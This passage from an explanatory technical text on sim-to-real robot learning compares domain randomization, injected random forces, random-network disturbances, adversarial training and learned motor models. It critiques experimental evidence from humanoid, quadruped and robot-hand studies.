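Too little variation can hurt performance more than too much, as an experiment by Cha and colleagues shows. They trained their 100-kilogram humanoid robot with three sets of ranges and measured how far its forward velocity strayed from the command. They apparently ran this test at 0.8 meters per second in a second simulator with ordinary parameters.

| Ranges | Link mass and friction, times default | Delay (ms) | Forward velocity error (m/s) |
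|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 5 | 0.3452 |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 10 | 0.2013 |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0 to 15 | 0.2651 |

Compared with the reference ranges, the wide ranges raised the error by 32 percent and the narrow ones by 71 percent. The policy trained on narrow ranges probably did badly because moving to a second simulator changes the physics. Sideways and turning velocities hardly depended on the ranges. Cha and colleagues attribute the wide ranges' higher error to conservative behavior, but the three policies could also have differed in how well their training had converged.

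Earlier work on a four-legged robot found that even fairly modest ranges reduced its top speed. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a Unitree Laikago to trot and pace without randomizing its dynamics, and the policies worked on the real robot without further training. The trotting policy handled an extra 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds of delay. When they randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and delay, the top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

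Other researchers had failed to transfer the same kinds of gait directly to the same robot model. Xie and colleagues attributed their success to giving the policy an estimate of the body's velocity and keeping the robot's joints soft, with a low gain on position errors. When they removed the velocity estimate or stiffened the joints, the policies failed on the real robot, with or without randomization.

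In the version without a velocity estimate, randomization raised the delay that the policy could tolerate in simulation from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it cut the extra mass the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms, and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. The robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance was of no use. Randomizing delay alone in the standard design raised the tolerance from 17 to 32 milliseconds, which would be valuable on a robot with slow electronics. Xie and colleagues conclude that designers should randomize only the parameters that matter. Designers can follow that advice only if they know which parameters matter, and Xie and colleagues expected the reality gap to be larger for running and jumping.

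### Why wider training sometimes helps

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's work on a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube, where training on wider ranges improved performance on the real hand. *AffordSim* (2026) found a smaller benefit for a robot arm putting a banana on a plate. In the real tests, the banana's position varied within a 10-centimeter window. Widening the window in simulated training from 10 to 20 centimeters raised the success rate of Pi 0.5, a large pretrained robot-control model, from 30 to 50 percent. At 30 centimeters the rate was 40 percent, but each setting had only ten trials, so the drop from 50 percent amounts to one trial.

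Unlike friction or mass, the banana's position is visible to the camera, so the policy can reach for where the banana is instead of compromising. *AffordSim* also increased the number of training demonstrations from 300 to 2,700 as the window grew, which kept them equally dense. The experiment therefore avoided much of the compromise and the sparser training data that wide ranges can cause.

Memory can also make hidden parameters partly visible. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing learning system with a module that estimates hidden parameters from recent experience. Across five simulated tasks, one of which varied friction from 0.05 to 4.5, the average reward rose from 473 to 669. Two of the tasks exaggerate the benefit because their goals depend on the hidden value. In one, a robot arm has to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right.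 Without those two tasks, the gain is 24 percent instead of 41.

The original system already had a memory, so the gain came from training the system explicitly to estimate the parameters. In a ball-throwing task, a simpler algorithm without the estimation module did better than either version. Memory does not fully solve the problem in walking robots either. The humanoid policies of Cha and colleagues had a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, but they still lost accuracy with the widest ranges.

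Gradual widening has stronger experimental support as a remedy for the learning problem. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) compared policies trained on the full ranges from the start with policies whose ranges grew during training. Gradual growth did better on all six simulated tasks, even where the ranges eventually reached full width. In those cases both policies ended up training on the same range of worlds, so the need to compromise across them can't explain the difference. Gradual growth probably helped because the policy learned easier worlds before harder ones.

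They also trained a robot arm to push a box with an unknown center of mass to a target, randomizing 17 parameters.

| Training | Simulated success (%) | Real success in 30 trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15 | 13 |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gradual widening by Tiboni and colleagues | 67 | 60 |

All ten policies trained on the full ranges from the start did worse than policies trained without randomization. They failed to learn any useful behavior, rather than learning to be too cautious. Even when the ranges were widened gradually, performance on two of the simulated tasks declined later in training, probably because the ranges began to include environments where the task was very hard or impossible.

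According to Tiboni and colleagues, the robot-hand project used a history-dependent policy and gradual widening, and found that gradual widening worked better than a fixed wide range. This explains much of the difference between its results and those of the Laikago, whose small network had no memory and trained on fixed ranges. Network size may also have contributed, but the evidence is weak. Pi 0.5 matched or outperformed the smaller models in the banana task at every width, but it also had far more pretraining. A proper test would train networks of several sizes on the same ranges until none improved further.

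How much an overly wide range hurts also depends on the task and how success is measured. A hand that turns a cube slowly can still complete the task, but slow walking counts against a policy that has to match a commanded speed. In the experiments above, overly wide ranges lowered top speed, increased tracking error and worsened the response to sudden changes. The knee-walking biped might have passed a test that recorded only whether the robot stayed up.

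### Letting an algorithm choose the ranges

Both narrow and wide ranges can do harm, so several methods adjust the sampling distribution automatically. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) concentrates training on difficult simulator settings. A second learning system proposes settings and is rewarded when the policy behaves differently in them than in the default settings. As the policy masters one set of difficult settings, the system proposes others.

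Mehta and colleagues trained policies for a simulated moon landing with engine strengths from 8 to 20. Policies trained with uniform sampling couldn't land with weak engines. The active method came close to a policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11, which generalized well over the whole range. But when the range began at 6, where a safe landing is practically impossible, the method kept selecting these strengths and the policy got worse. The researchers had to correct the range by hand.

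Mozifian and colleagues do nearly the opposite and shift training toward worlds where the policy can do well. Their method changes the settings $\phi$ of the sampling distribution $p_\phi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[J_z(\pi)\log p_\phi(z)\big]-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_\phi\big)$$

where $p$ is the designer's initial wide distribution, $z$ a list of simulator parameters and $J_z(\pi)$ the policy's expected reward with those parameters. The first term favors worlds that yield high rewards. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes distance from the initial distribution, so that training doesn't shrink to a few easy worlds.

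For the hopper's torso size, the method narrowed an initial range of −0.1 to 0.2 to about 0.0015 to 0.09, close to the range where the task is solvable. For friction, however, it produced a range of −3 to 3, which includes physically impossible negative values. The method evaluates a world by whether the policy can earn reward in it, which is a poor indicator of whether the world is realistic.

Tiboni and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. They seek the most varied distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

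$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha$$

Here $\nu_\phi$ is the sampling distribution and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy, which is highest when every world in the allowed ranges is equally likely. $\mathcal{G}$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ succeeds in a world drawn from $\nu_\phi$, and $\alpha$ is now the minimum acceptable value of $\mathcal{G}$, set to 0.5. After each batch of episodes, the method widens the distribution by a limited step. If $\mathcal{G}$ falls below $\alpha$, the method shifts the distribution back toward easier worlds.

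The designer still has to define success. In tests with the hopper, the range widened, but the policy's median reward dropped about as far as the chosen threshold allowed. The method thus lets the designer control how much performance to give up for robustness, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff.

All of these methods start from a list of parameters that a person has written. The method of Mehta and colleagues requires a prescribed set of parameters with a range for each. Mozifian and colleagues choose among values of torso size, density, friction and joint damping. The 17 parameters in the box-pushing task are the box's mass and center of mass, the surface friction, and the damping and friction of the arm's joints.

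Randomizing a very long list of parameters is not an easy solution, because Mehta and colleagues point to evidence that the training required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Randomizing only the obvious ones is also risky. Tiboni and colleagues found that randomizing the center of mass alone was not enough for smooth pushing on the real robot arm.

For the quadruped, entropy maximization over mass and friction could automatically extend training to an oily floor. But no value of $\phi$ gives any probability to a leg that bends, because leg stiffness isn't one of the randomized parameters. A cracked leg on the real robot also wouldn't affect when the widening stops, because the success rate $\mathcal{G}$ is measured only in simulated episodes.

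## Simulation tests with physics the training simulator lacked

Researchers can add a missing mechanism, such as a springy joint, to a simulator after training and then test the policy with it. They usually train in one simulator and test in another. The second simulator already calculates contacts and motion a little differently, so a good test includes two runs there, one with the added mechanism and one without. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a fall came from the mechanism or from the change of simulator. Xie and colleagues recommend comparing simulators to find out where a robot needs randomization at all. But this comparison can't reveal the effect of something both simulators omit, such as the battery.

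### A spring between the motor and the leg

In a rigid joint, the motor and the leg segment turn as one piece. Without gravity and friction, the joint obeys

$$(I_\ell+I_m)\,\ddot q=\tau$$

where $q$ is the joint angle, $\ddot q$ its acceleration and $\tau$ the motor's torque. $I_\ell$ is the inertia of the leg segment, or how strongly it resists a change in rotation, and $I_m$ is the inertia of the motor. Gears magnify $I_m$. MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the manual of a common robot simulator, explains that the rotor's own inertia counts multiplied by the square of the gear ratio.

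Now put a spring of stiffness $k$ between the two parts. The motor gets its own angle $q_m$, and the joint needs two equations:

$$I_\ell\,\ddot q=k(q_m-q),\qquad I_m\,\ddot q_m=\tau-k(q_m-q)$$

The motor winds up the spring, and only the spring turns the leg. Describing the state of the rigid joint takes two numbers, an angle and a speed, while describing the springy joint takes four.

Suppose the motor suddenly applies a constant torque to a joint at rest. The rigid joint immediately accelerates at $\tau/(I_\ell+I_m)$ and continues at that rate. In the springy joint, the leg's acceleration is

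$$\ddot q(t)=\frac{\tau}{I_\ell+I_m}\,(1-\cos\omega t),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{k\left(\frac{1}{I_\ell}+\frac{1}{I_m}\right)}$$

If the quadruped's knee has 0.05 kg·m² of inertia on each side of a spring with a stiffness of 50 newton-meters per radian, the leg hardly moves at first. A policy that acts 50 times per second issues its next command after 20 milliseconds, when the leg's acceleration is only 37 percent of what it would be with a rigid joint. The acceleration peaks at twice the rigid value after 70 milliseconds and returns to zero after 140. In a real joint, damping would make these swings die away.

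No choice of mass or friction makes a rigid joint start late and overshoot like this. A heavier leg accelerates less but still starts at once, and friction only slows it. A randomized motor delay can imitate the late start but not the overshoot. But with a spring 100 times as stiff, each swing lasts only 14 milliseconds and mostly averages out before the policy acts again, so rigid simulators can be good enough for stiff robots.

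### Missing physics as an extra torque

A rigid simulator can imitate some missing effects if a programmer adds an extra torque $\tau_x$ to the motor's torque:

$$(I_\ell+I_m)\,\ddot q=\tau+\tau_x$$

An engineer can calculate the $\tau_x$ that would have produced any recorded motion of the joint. But to imitate the effect in new situations, the simulator needs a rule for $\tau_x$ that uses only quantities it contains.

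| Missing effect | Extra torque that imitates it | What the rule needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Thick grease in the joint | $-b\,\dot q$ | Joint speed |
| Spring that pulls the joint toward a rest angle $q_0$ | $-k(q-q_0)$ | Joint angle |
| Spring between motor and leg | $k(1+I_m/I_\ell)(q_m-q)-\tau$ | Motor angle, which the rigid simulator lacks |
| Command delayed by a time $d$ | $\tau(t-d)-\tau(t)$ | Earlier commands |

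The second and third rows both involve a spring, but only the spring with a fixed rest angle has a rule based on the rigid joint's current state. A spring between motor and leg can be wound forward or backward while the joint has the same angle, speed and command. A rule for this spring would therefore need memory of recent commands and movements to determine how far the spring has wound up.

Joint torques cannot reproduce some effects. Torques can't change a sensor reading without moving the joint, and they can't push directly on the robot's trunk, which has no motor. A cracked shin that bends is even harder to reproduce, because the foot moves relative to the trunk while the joint sensor readings stay the same. In a rigid simulator, the joint angles fully determine where the foot is relative to the trunk.

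Cha and colleagues apply the same bookkeeping to a whole robot. They split each term in its equations into a default part and a deviation, then move all the deviations to the side of the motor torques:

$$\bar M(q)\,\ddot q+\bar h(q,\dot q)=\tau+\tau_x(s;\xi)$$

$\bar M$ contains the default masses and inertias, $\bar h$ contains the other default forces, including gravity and ground contact, $s$ is the robot's state, and $\xi$ contains the randomized parameters. For example, increasing the mass from $\bar M$ to $M$ adds $-(M-\bar M)\ddot q$ to $\tau_x$. Domain randomization is thus one way to add extra torques, but only those that the simulator's parameters can generate.

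Cha and colleagues write that transfer to the real robot requires the robot's extra torque to be in this restricted set. This is the realizability assumption again, and the puck with the packet of chips showed that it is too strict as a condition for success. But the equation does suggest a remedy, which is to draw the extra torques from a wider set.

### Random forces

The simplest way to train for physics the simulator lacks is to push the simulated robot at random. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) kept masses and frictions fixed and added a random force, drawn from a uniform distribution centered on zero, to each degree of freedom at every time step. The designer had to choose only 7 to 13 ranges, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomization.

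To set the ranges, they ran a hand-written controller several times on a real robot arm and in simulation, and adjusted the simulation until its trajectories varied about as much as the real ones. The size of the disturbances therefore reflects whatever physics affected those runs, including any that nobody had identified, but not effects that appear only in other movements or after months of wear.

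On the real arm, a memoryless policy trained with random forces reached its target in 18 of 21 trials and pushed a puck to its goal in 17 of 21. Domain randomization succeeded in 13 reaching trials and 7 pushing trials. It took several days to tune, while random forces took a few hours. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than domain randomization, because neither method was clearly ahead in their more detailed results. They allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after training, and more tuning might have helped domain randomization.

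Random forces imitate jolts and jitter well but steady loads badly, because forces drawn independently at each step tend to cancel. If each force is limited to $F$, the average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about $0.06F$. A steady push of $0.5F$ for 100 steps is more than eight standard deviations from zero, so training will almost never include one.

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, added a steady component for walking robots. The motor torque in their training simulator is

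$$\tau=K_p(q^*-q)-K_d\,\dot q+\tau_r+\tau_o$$

Here $q^*$ is the target joint angle that the policy outputs, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the motor corrects errors in angle and speed. The simulator redraws $\tau_r$ at every step and draws the offset $\tau_o$ once per episode. In the version that worked best, half of the simulated robots received only $\tau_r$ and the other half only $\tau_o$.

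A torque offset $\tau_o$ shifts the joint's resting angle by $\tau_o/K_p$. With their $K_p$ of 80, an offset of 8 newton-meters shifts it by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. A heavy load or a slightly misaligned joint has a similar effect, though the torque from a real load changes as the leg bends.

The four-legged ANYmal C has springs between the motors and legs. Campanaro and colleagues reproduced the joints' dynamics in a second simulator, using a network trained on motor data. These dynamics were absent when the policies were trained with random torques. Each policy had to move the robot at least 2.5 meters up randomly generated stairs in 8 seconds, with 50 staircases per condition. When the researchers varied the trunk's mass from 22 to 65 kilograms, compared with 27 kilograms in training, the extended method did 53 percent better on average than random forces alone.

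Training with random disturbances can therefore produce a policy that works with a spring between motor and leg, even if the disturbances cannot reproduce the spring's effects. The policies also received a short history of joint errors and speeds, which may have helped them respond to the spring's hidden state. Every condition included the springs, so the comparison doesn't show how much they reduced performance.

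Campanaro and colleagues argue that random torques imitate delay, because they make a joint reach its target sooner or later than usual. *HiLo* (2025), which used the method on a humanoid robot, reports instead that it fails to account for response delay, and adds a randomized delay separately. The table above is more consistent with *HiLo*'s finding, because the torque needed to imitate a delay depends on earlier commands, while random torques are drawn without regard to them.

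### Random networks and a humanoid with springy joints

In the expanded-range test, Cha and colleagues used random networks whose torques depend on the robot's state. This lets the torques behave like a spring or like grease, which random torques that ignore the state can't do. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 units and receives the joint angles and speeds, the last command, the foot contacts and other simulated quantities. Its weights stay fixed for an episode, so each episode has its own strange but consistent physics. OpenAI's robot-hand project had earlier used randomly weighted networks in a similar way.

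The extra torque is limited to 50 newton-meters at a joint, and the extra force on the trunk is limited to 80 newtons, about 8 percent of the robot's weight. Cha and colleagues applied disturbances to only half of the simulated robots, which they found necessary for learning a proper gait.

In March 2026 they reported tests of three training methods, using three policies per method with different random seeds. They trained the policies in the simulator Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo, commanding them to walk forward at 0.8 meters per second. In one condition they raised joint damping and friction to the top of the domain-randomization ranges. In another they added a spring of 250 newton-meters per radian to each joint. The table gives average forward speeds in meters per second.

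| Training | Ordinary joints | High damping and friction | Added springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random force injection | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three domain-randomized policies collapsed, and the reported speed of 0.00 is that of the third. The random-network policies kept walking but lost more than half their speed.

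Cha and colleagues describe the springs as joint elasticity that domain randomization cannot capture, but each spring pulls its joint toward its starting angle rather than connecting the motor to the leg. According to MuJoCo's manual, the joint stiffness setting produces a force proportional to the distance from a rest position, which is the second row of the table of extra torques. This force adds no hidden state, and a network that receives the joint angle can represent it. At 250 newton-meters per radian, the spring reaches the 50-newton-meter training limit when the joint is about 11 degrees from rest, so near the rest angle the test used a type of disturbance that the random networks could produce in training. A spring between motor and leg would have been a harder test.

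The domain-randomized policies were also weak without the added spring. They walked at about half the commanded speed with ordinary joints and at a fifth of it with high damping, although their training had included that damping. Some of their failure may therefore have had little to do with missing physics. With ordinary joints, they averaged 0.42 meters per second under a steady command of 0.8, which implies a root-mean-square error of at least 0.38. Yet the study elsewhere reports an error of 0.20 for domain randomization at this speed in ordinary MuJoCo, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

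Cha and colleagues' version of random force injection also differed slightly from that of Campanaro and colleagues. It multiplied the motor's torque by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of adding a constant offset. Such a factor adds no torque when the motor is idle, while a spring still pulls. The ranking also depends on the rest of the setup. In the study's first version, which used a different controller and a slower commanded speed of 0.4 meters per second, Cha and colleagues found that policies trained with random forces could walk against springs of the same stiffness.

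In a second group of tests, the testers softened the contact between foot and floor, made the terrain uneven, altered the shape and mass of the feet, and applied all these changes together for 60 seconds. The three domain-randomized policies fell within 6 seconds. One policy trained with random forces fell after 12 seconds and another after 52. All three random-network policies lasted the full minute, averaging 0.47 meters per second.

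This result is more impressive than the spring test, because nobody built the random networks to imitate soft floors or misshapen feet. But the test applied all the changes at once, so readers can't tell which ones hurt the other policies' performance. Foot mass may not have been new to the domain-randomized policies, which had trained with varied link masses. Three policies per method is also a small sample.

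### Trained adversaries

Random disturbances seldom find a policy's worst weakness. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed training a second network, the adversary, to find it. The adversary applied forces to chosen parts of a simulated robot and earned a reward whenever the robot lost one. Vinitsky and colleagues used a variant in which the adversary adds its own action to the policy's:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r\big(s_t,\;a_t+\alpha\,\bar a_t\big)\right]$$

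The policy, with weights $\theta$, chooses $a_t$, and the adversary, with weights $\phi$, chooses $\bar a_t$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the adversary's strength. In the experiments, the policy's commands ranged from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25.

An adversary that observes the robot's state could in principle imitate grease, a spring with a fixed rest angle, or any other effect that acts through the motors, depends on that state, and is no larger than a quarter of the command range. In practice, a policy trained against one adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to always lean north and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction.

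The researchers confirmed the problem by swapping adversaries between training runs. A policy did well against the adversary it had trained with and very badly against those from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same limits. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, still did well in the same test.

They then tested the policies in worlds where some parts of the robot's body had high friction and others low friction. In training, the adversaries had never changed friction, and domain randomization had only scaled it uniformly across the whole body. The table gives the average reward for three simulated robots over eight such tests and ten training runs.

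| Training | One-legged hopper | Two-legged runner | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Disturbing the motors helped the robots cope with a change in friction, most of all the hopper. Domain randomization still did best for two of the three robots, which is unsurprising because it had varied friction. Its poor result for the runner came partly from a bad choice of friction range. Robustness did not keep increasing with more adversaries, and the hopper's test results peaked at three.

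Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that action disturbances represent only a restricted class of systems, and that their own test worlds may lie outside it. They suggest a more powerful adversary that changes the dynamics directly. They also suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because Pinto's team picked the leg joints carefully. That method's success may therefore have depended partly on human judgment about where a robot is vulnerable.

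### Motor models learned from recordings

Engineers can measure real disturbances instead of generating artificial ones with random networks or adversaries. Campanaro and colleagues describe a method that Hwangbo and colleagues introduced in 2019 for robots with springs in their joints. It trains a network on hardware recordings to predict the torque that reaches the joint from recent joint-angle errors and speeds. This history makes up for the missing motor angle, since a joint that has lagged behind its commands for several steps probably has a wound-up spring. The method can therefore imitate the effect in the third row of the table, which a rule based only on the current state can't do. The network for the Go1's motors in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* served the same purpose.

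A residual model is similar but learns only the correction to an existing simulator. It learns one $\tau_x$ from real data, whereas the random-network method trains on many invented ones.

The recordings limit what such a model can imitate. A network trained on fresh motors with a full battery has no data on worn gears or a sagging voltage. Collecting the data can also be difficult. Campanaro and colleagues point out that engineers cannot directly measure the torque of direct-drive motors, and Cha and colleagues note that some methods need a partly working policy before they can record anything useful. But if an effect influences the recordings, the model can learn to reproduce it even when the engineer doesn't know its cause. Domain randomization or an invented disturbance may not reproduce such an effect.

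### Who chooses the disturbances

Cha and colleagues hypothesize that random networks cover more of the possible mismatches between simulation and reality than domain randomization does, and they say their experiments confirm this. The evidence suggests that the method helps a policy tolerate more kinds of errors. But in each method, people or their recordings still determine where the disturbance enters, what it can depend on and how large it can get.

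| Method | Where it enters | What it can depend on | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forces, Valassakis and colleagues | Joints of the arm and the pushed object | Nothing | Ranges tuned to real runs |
| Random torques and offsets, Campanaro and colleagues | Leg joints | Nothing | Torque limits set by the designer |
| Random networks, Cha and colleagues | Leg joints and trunk | Current state and last command | 50 newton-meters and 80 newtons |
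| Adversaries, Vinitsky and colleagues | Motor commands | Current state and last action | A quarter of the command range |
| Learned motor models | Motors | Recent joint errors and speeds | The recordings |

These choices sometimes have more to do with training than with the real world. Campanaro and colleagues applied no forces to the trunk because ANYmal C learned to pronk (leap with all four legs at once) when those forces exceeded 5 newtons. That reason is unrelated to how hard a robot's trunk may be pushed in reality. Cha and colleagues built their networks to produce no torque when all inputs are zero because they assumed that simulation and reality differ least when the robot is at rest in its default pose.

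The first version of their study also cites the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough network with the right weights can approximate practically any continuous function. But training draws the weights at random. The March 2026 study used about 980 million simulated steps, enough for roughly 200,000 full-length disturbed episodes, and each network has more than 3,000 weights. So few draws across so many weights will rarely produce a network close to any particular function. The bound for infinitely many worlds has the same problem. When the method works, it is probably because the policy has learned a way of walking that suits many different disturbances.

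In the running example, a policy trained this way might cope well with a weak battery, which reduces the torque at the joints. It is less likely to handle a cracked shin, because in training the foot never moved without a change in the joint sensor readings.

Testers also choose which physics to call unmodeled. The springs added in the humanoid test are an ordinary setting in MuJoCo, and *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) randomizes joint stiffness. Once someone has thought of a factor, a team can often build it into training. *Elastra* (2026) simulates mattresses and trampolines with their own moving parts and trains humanoid controllers on them. Its tests include mattresses with one eighth the stiffness of the softest in the initial training, so softness is now a modeled factor tested outside its initial training range.

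In the humanoid study, the same team designed the disturbances and picked the tests. Both the disturbances and the springs also act as torques on the joints. The new physics in the racing-game update that Grooten and colleagues tested was chosen more independently.

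## Trials on real robots under conditions never simulated

Projects on a robot hand at OpenAI and a four-legged robot at ETH Zurich provide the best-known evidence that randomized simulation can prepare a real robot for conditions absent from its simulator.

### How the robot hand's ranges grew

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand to solve a Rubik’s Cube. A standard solver worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy had memory and trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

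Its randomization ranges came from an algorithm called automatic domain randomization. The algorithm starts from a single simulated world, calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. From then on it mixes ordinary training episodes with boundary tests, which work like this:

1. Pick one parameter at random, such as the size of the cube, and one end of its current range.
2. Set the parameter to exactly that value and draw all the others from their current ranges.
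3. Run the policy, count the goals it reaches, and store the count with earlier results for the same end of the same range.
4. Once enough results have accumulated, average them and clear the store. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move it inward.

Suppose the lower limit of the quadruped's friction range is 0.4. If the robot walks well at 0.4, with its mass drawn as usual, the limit drops to, say, 0.38. If the robot keeps falling, the limit rises to 0.42. Each test fixes only one parameter at its limit, so the algorithm tests the policy on several extreme values at once only by chance.

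Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by their entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of the range for parameter $i$. This is the average logarithm of the widths. If it rises by 1, the ranges have become about 2.7 times as wide on (geometric) average. The value itself depends on the units of measurement, so only differences between policies matter.

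### Results on the real hand

The first test used a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand and 500 in a simulator with older, hand-tuned randomization ranges.

| Ranges | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
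|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The widest ranges were about 3.6 times as wide as the narrowest, and the real hand did over 20 times better with them, but some of that improvement may come from additional training. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, taken after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, and the last two policies trained for longer with more computing power.

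The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned and the large automatic ranges, because those two policies had the same network, settings and training time. The hand-tuned policy scored slightly higher in simulation but averaged only 2.7 successes on the real hand, compared with 13.3 for the automatic one. However, the hand-tuned ranges were at a disadvantage because the team had tuned them for an earlier version of the hand and did not retune them.

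A policy from the team's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes on that earlier version of the hand, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it unchanged on the updated one. In the meantime they had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight and built a new cage around the hand, mostly to improve grip and durability. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the hardware and the simulator explain the drop, although a new simulator can't affect a finished policy on a real hand. With 10 trials the size of the drop is uncertain, but this is a rare trial of a domain-randomized policy under changes that nobody had chosen as a test.

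For the Rubik's cube, the team had the hand apply a fixed scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube to a solved cube, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled one. The best policy completed half of the sequence, including 15 face rotations, in 6 of 10 trials and the full sequence in 2 of 10. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) announced these results as 60 and 20 percent. Both figures come from trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles, the policy got halfway in two trials and never finished. The success rates are also uncertain because there were only ten trials, and 2 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

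### A glove, a blanket and a plush giraffe

While the hand worked on the cube, the team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these, but it kept flipping the cube and turning its faces. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how well it did, and claimed only that the hand could still perform "multiple" rotations and flips. OpenAI wrote in its public post that the hand managed most rotations and flips, "though not at peak performance". Neither account includes how often the hand dropped the cube.

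Training had prepared the policy for more than the list of props suggests. The simulator varied friction and geometry, the main things a glove changes, and added delays and play in the motors. It also included disturbances generated by random neural networks, so the jolt from a plush giraffe's poke may have been familiar even though the giraffe was new. The policy's handling of tied fingers is harder to explain this way, because tying them limits which movements the hand can make.

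Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of a related fault in simulation. They ran 10,000 trials of 50 flips each and locked a random joint after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth. With an undamaged hand, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 as the policy picked up information about the cube and the hand. After a joint locked, the chance of failure jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where a joint had been locked from the start, and in those trials it never did as well as with an undamaged hand. Wiping the policy's memory mid-trial also slowed it temporarily, which is good evidence that its adaptation depends on memory.

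### From rigid ground to mud and snow

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a policy for the four-legged ANYmal robot in simulation on rigid hills, steps and stairs. The policy used no camera, only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures tilt and acceleration. Outdoors, the robots walked through mud, moss, snow, thick vegetation and running water, none of which were in the simulator. In a forest, an older hand-designed controller often failed on loose branches, vegetation and mud. The learned policy never failed there, but Lee and colleagues do not report the number of runs.

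In an indoor test, the robot carried a 10-kilogram load, 22.7 percent of its weight. The simulation had never included a payload, but the robot still climbed steps up to 13.4 centimeters high. The older controller couldn't climb any step with the load.

The policy also drove two robots in a DARPA competition for underground search, where people could steer the robots remotely but not touch them. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. After $n$ independent trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95 percent confidence, a bound that *Physical AI* recommends reporting. For four missions, it is 53 percent. The competition also used an urban course with stairs, which training had covered, so it is better evidence of endurance than of robustness to unmodeled ground.

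Lee and colleagues randomized friction, pushed the simulated robot around and added sensor noise. They also used a learned model of the motors. They found that randomization and realistic motors were not sufficient for rough terrain, and they credit three additions:

- **Memory.** The policy receives the last two seconds of sensor readings. Under a steady sideways push it strayed 35.5 percent less than a version that received only the latest reading.
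- **A privileged teacher.** A first policy learns with access to the exact terrain and contact forces, and the final policy learns to imitate it using only the robot's own sensors. A policy trained without the teacher could not walk up a slope or over a step.
- **A terrain curriculum.** The simulator keeps choosing terrain that the policy can cross between 50 and 90 percent of the time. Uniformly random terrain gave clearly lower success rates.

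All three comparisons were in simulation, on rigid ground. They show what the policy needed in order to learn to cross rough terrain. Nobody tested the weaker versions in mud, so how much each addition contributed there is unknown.

### Does speed explain the disagreement?

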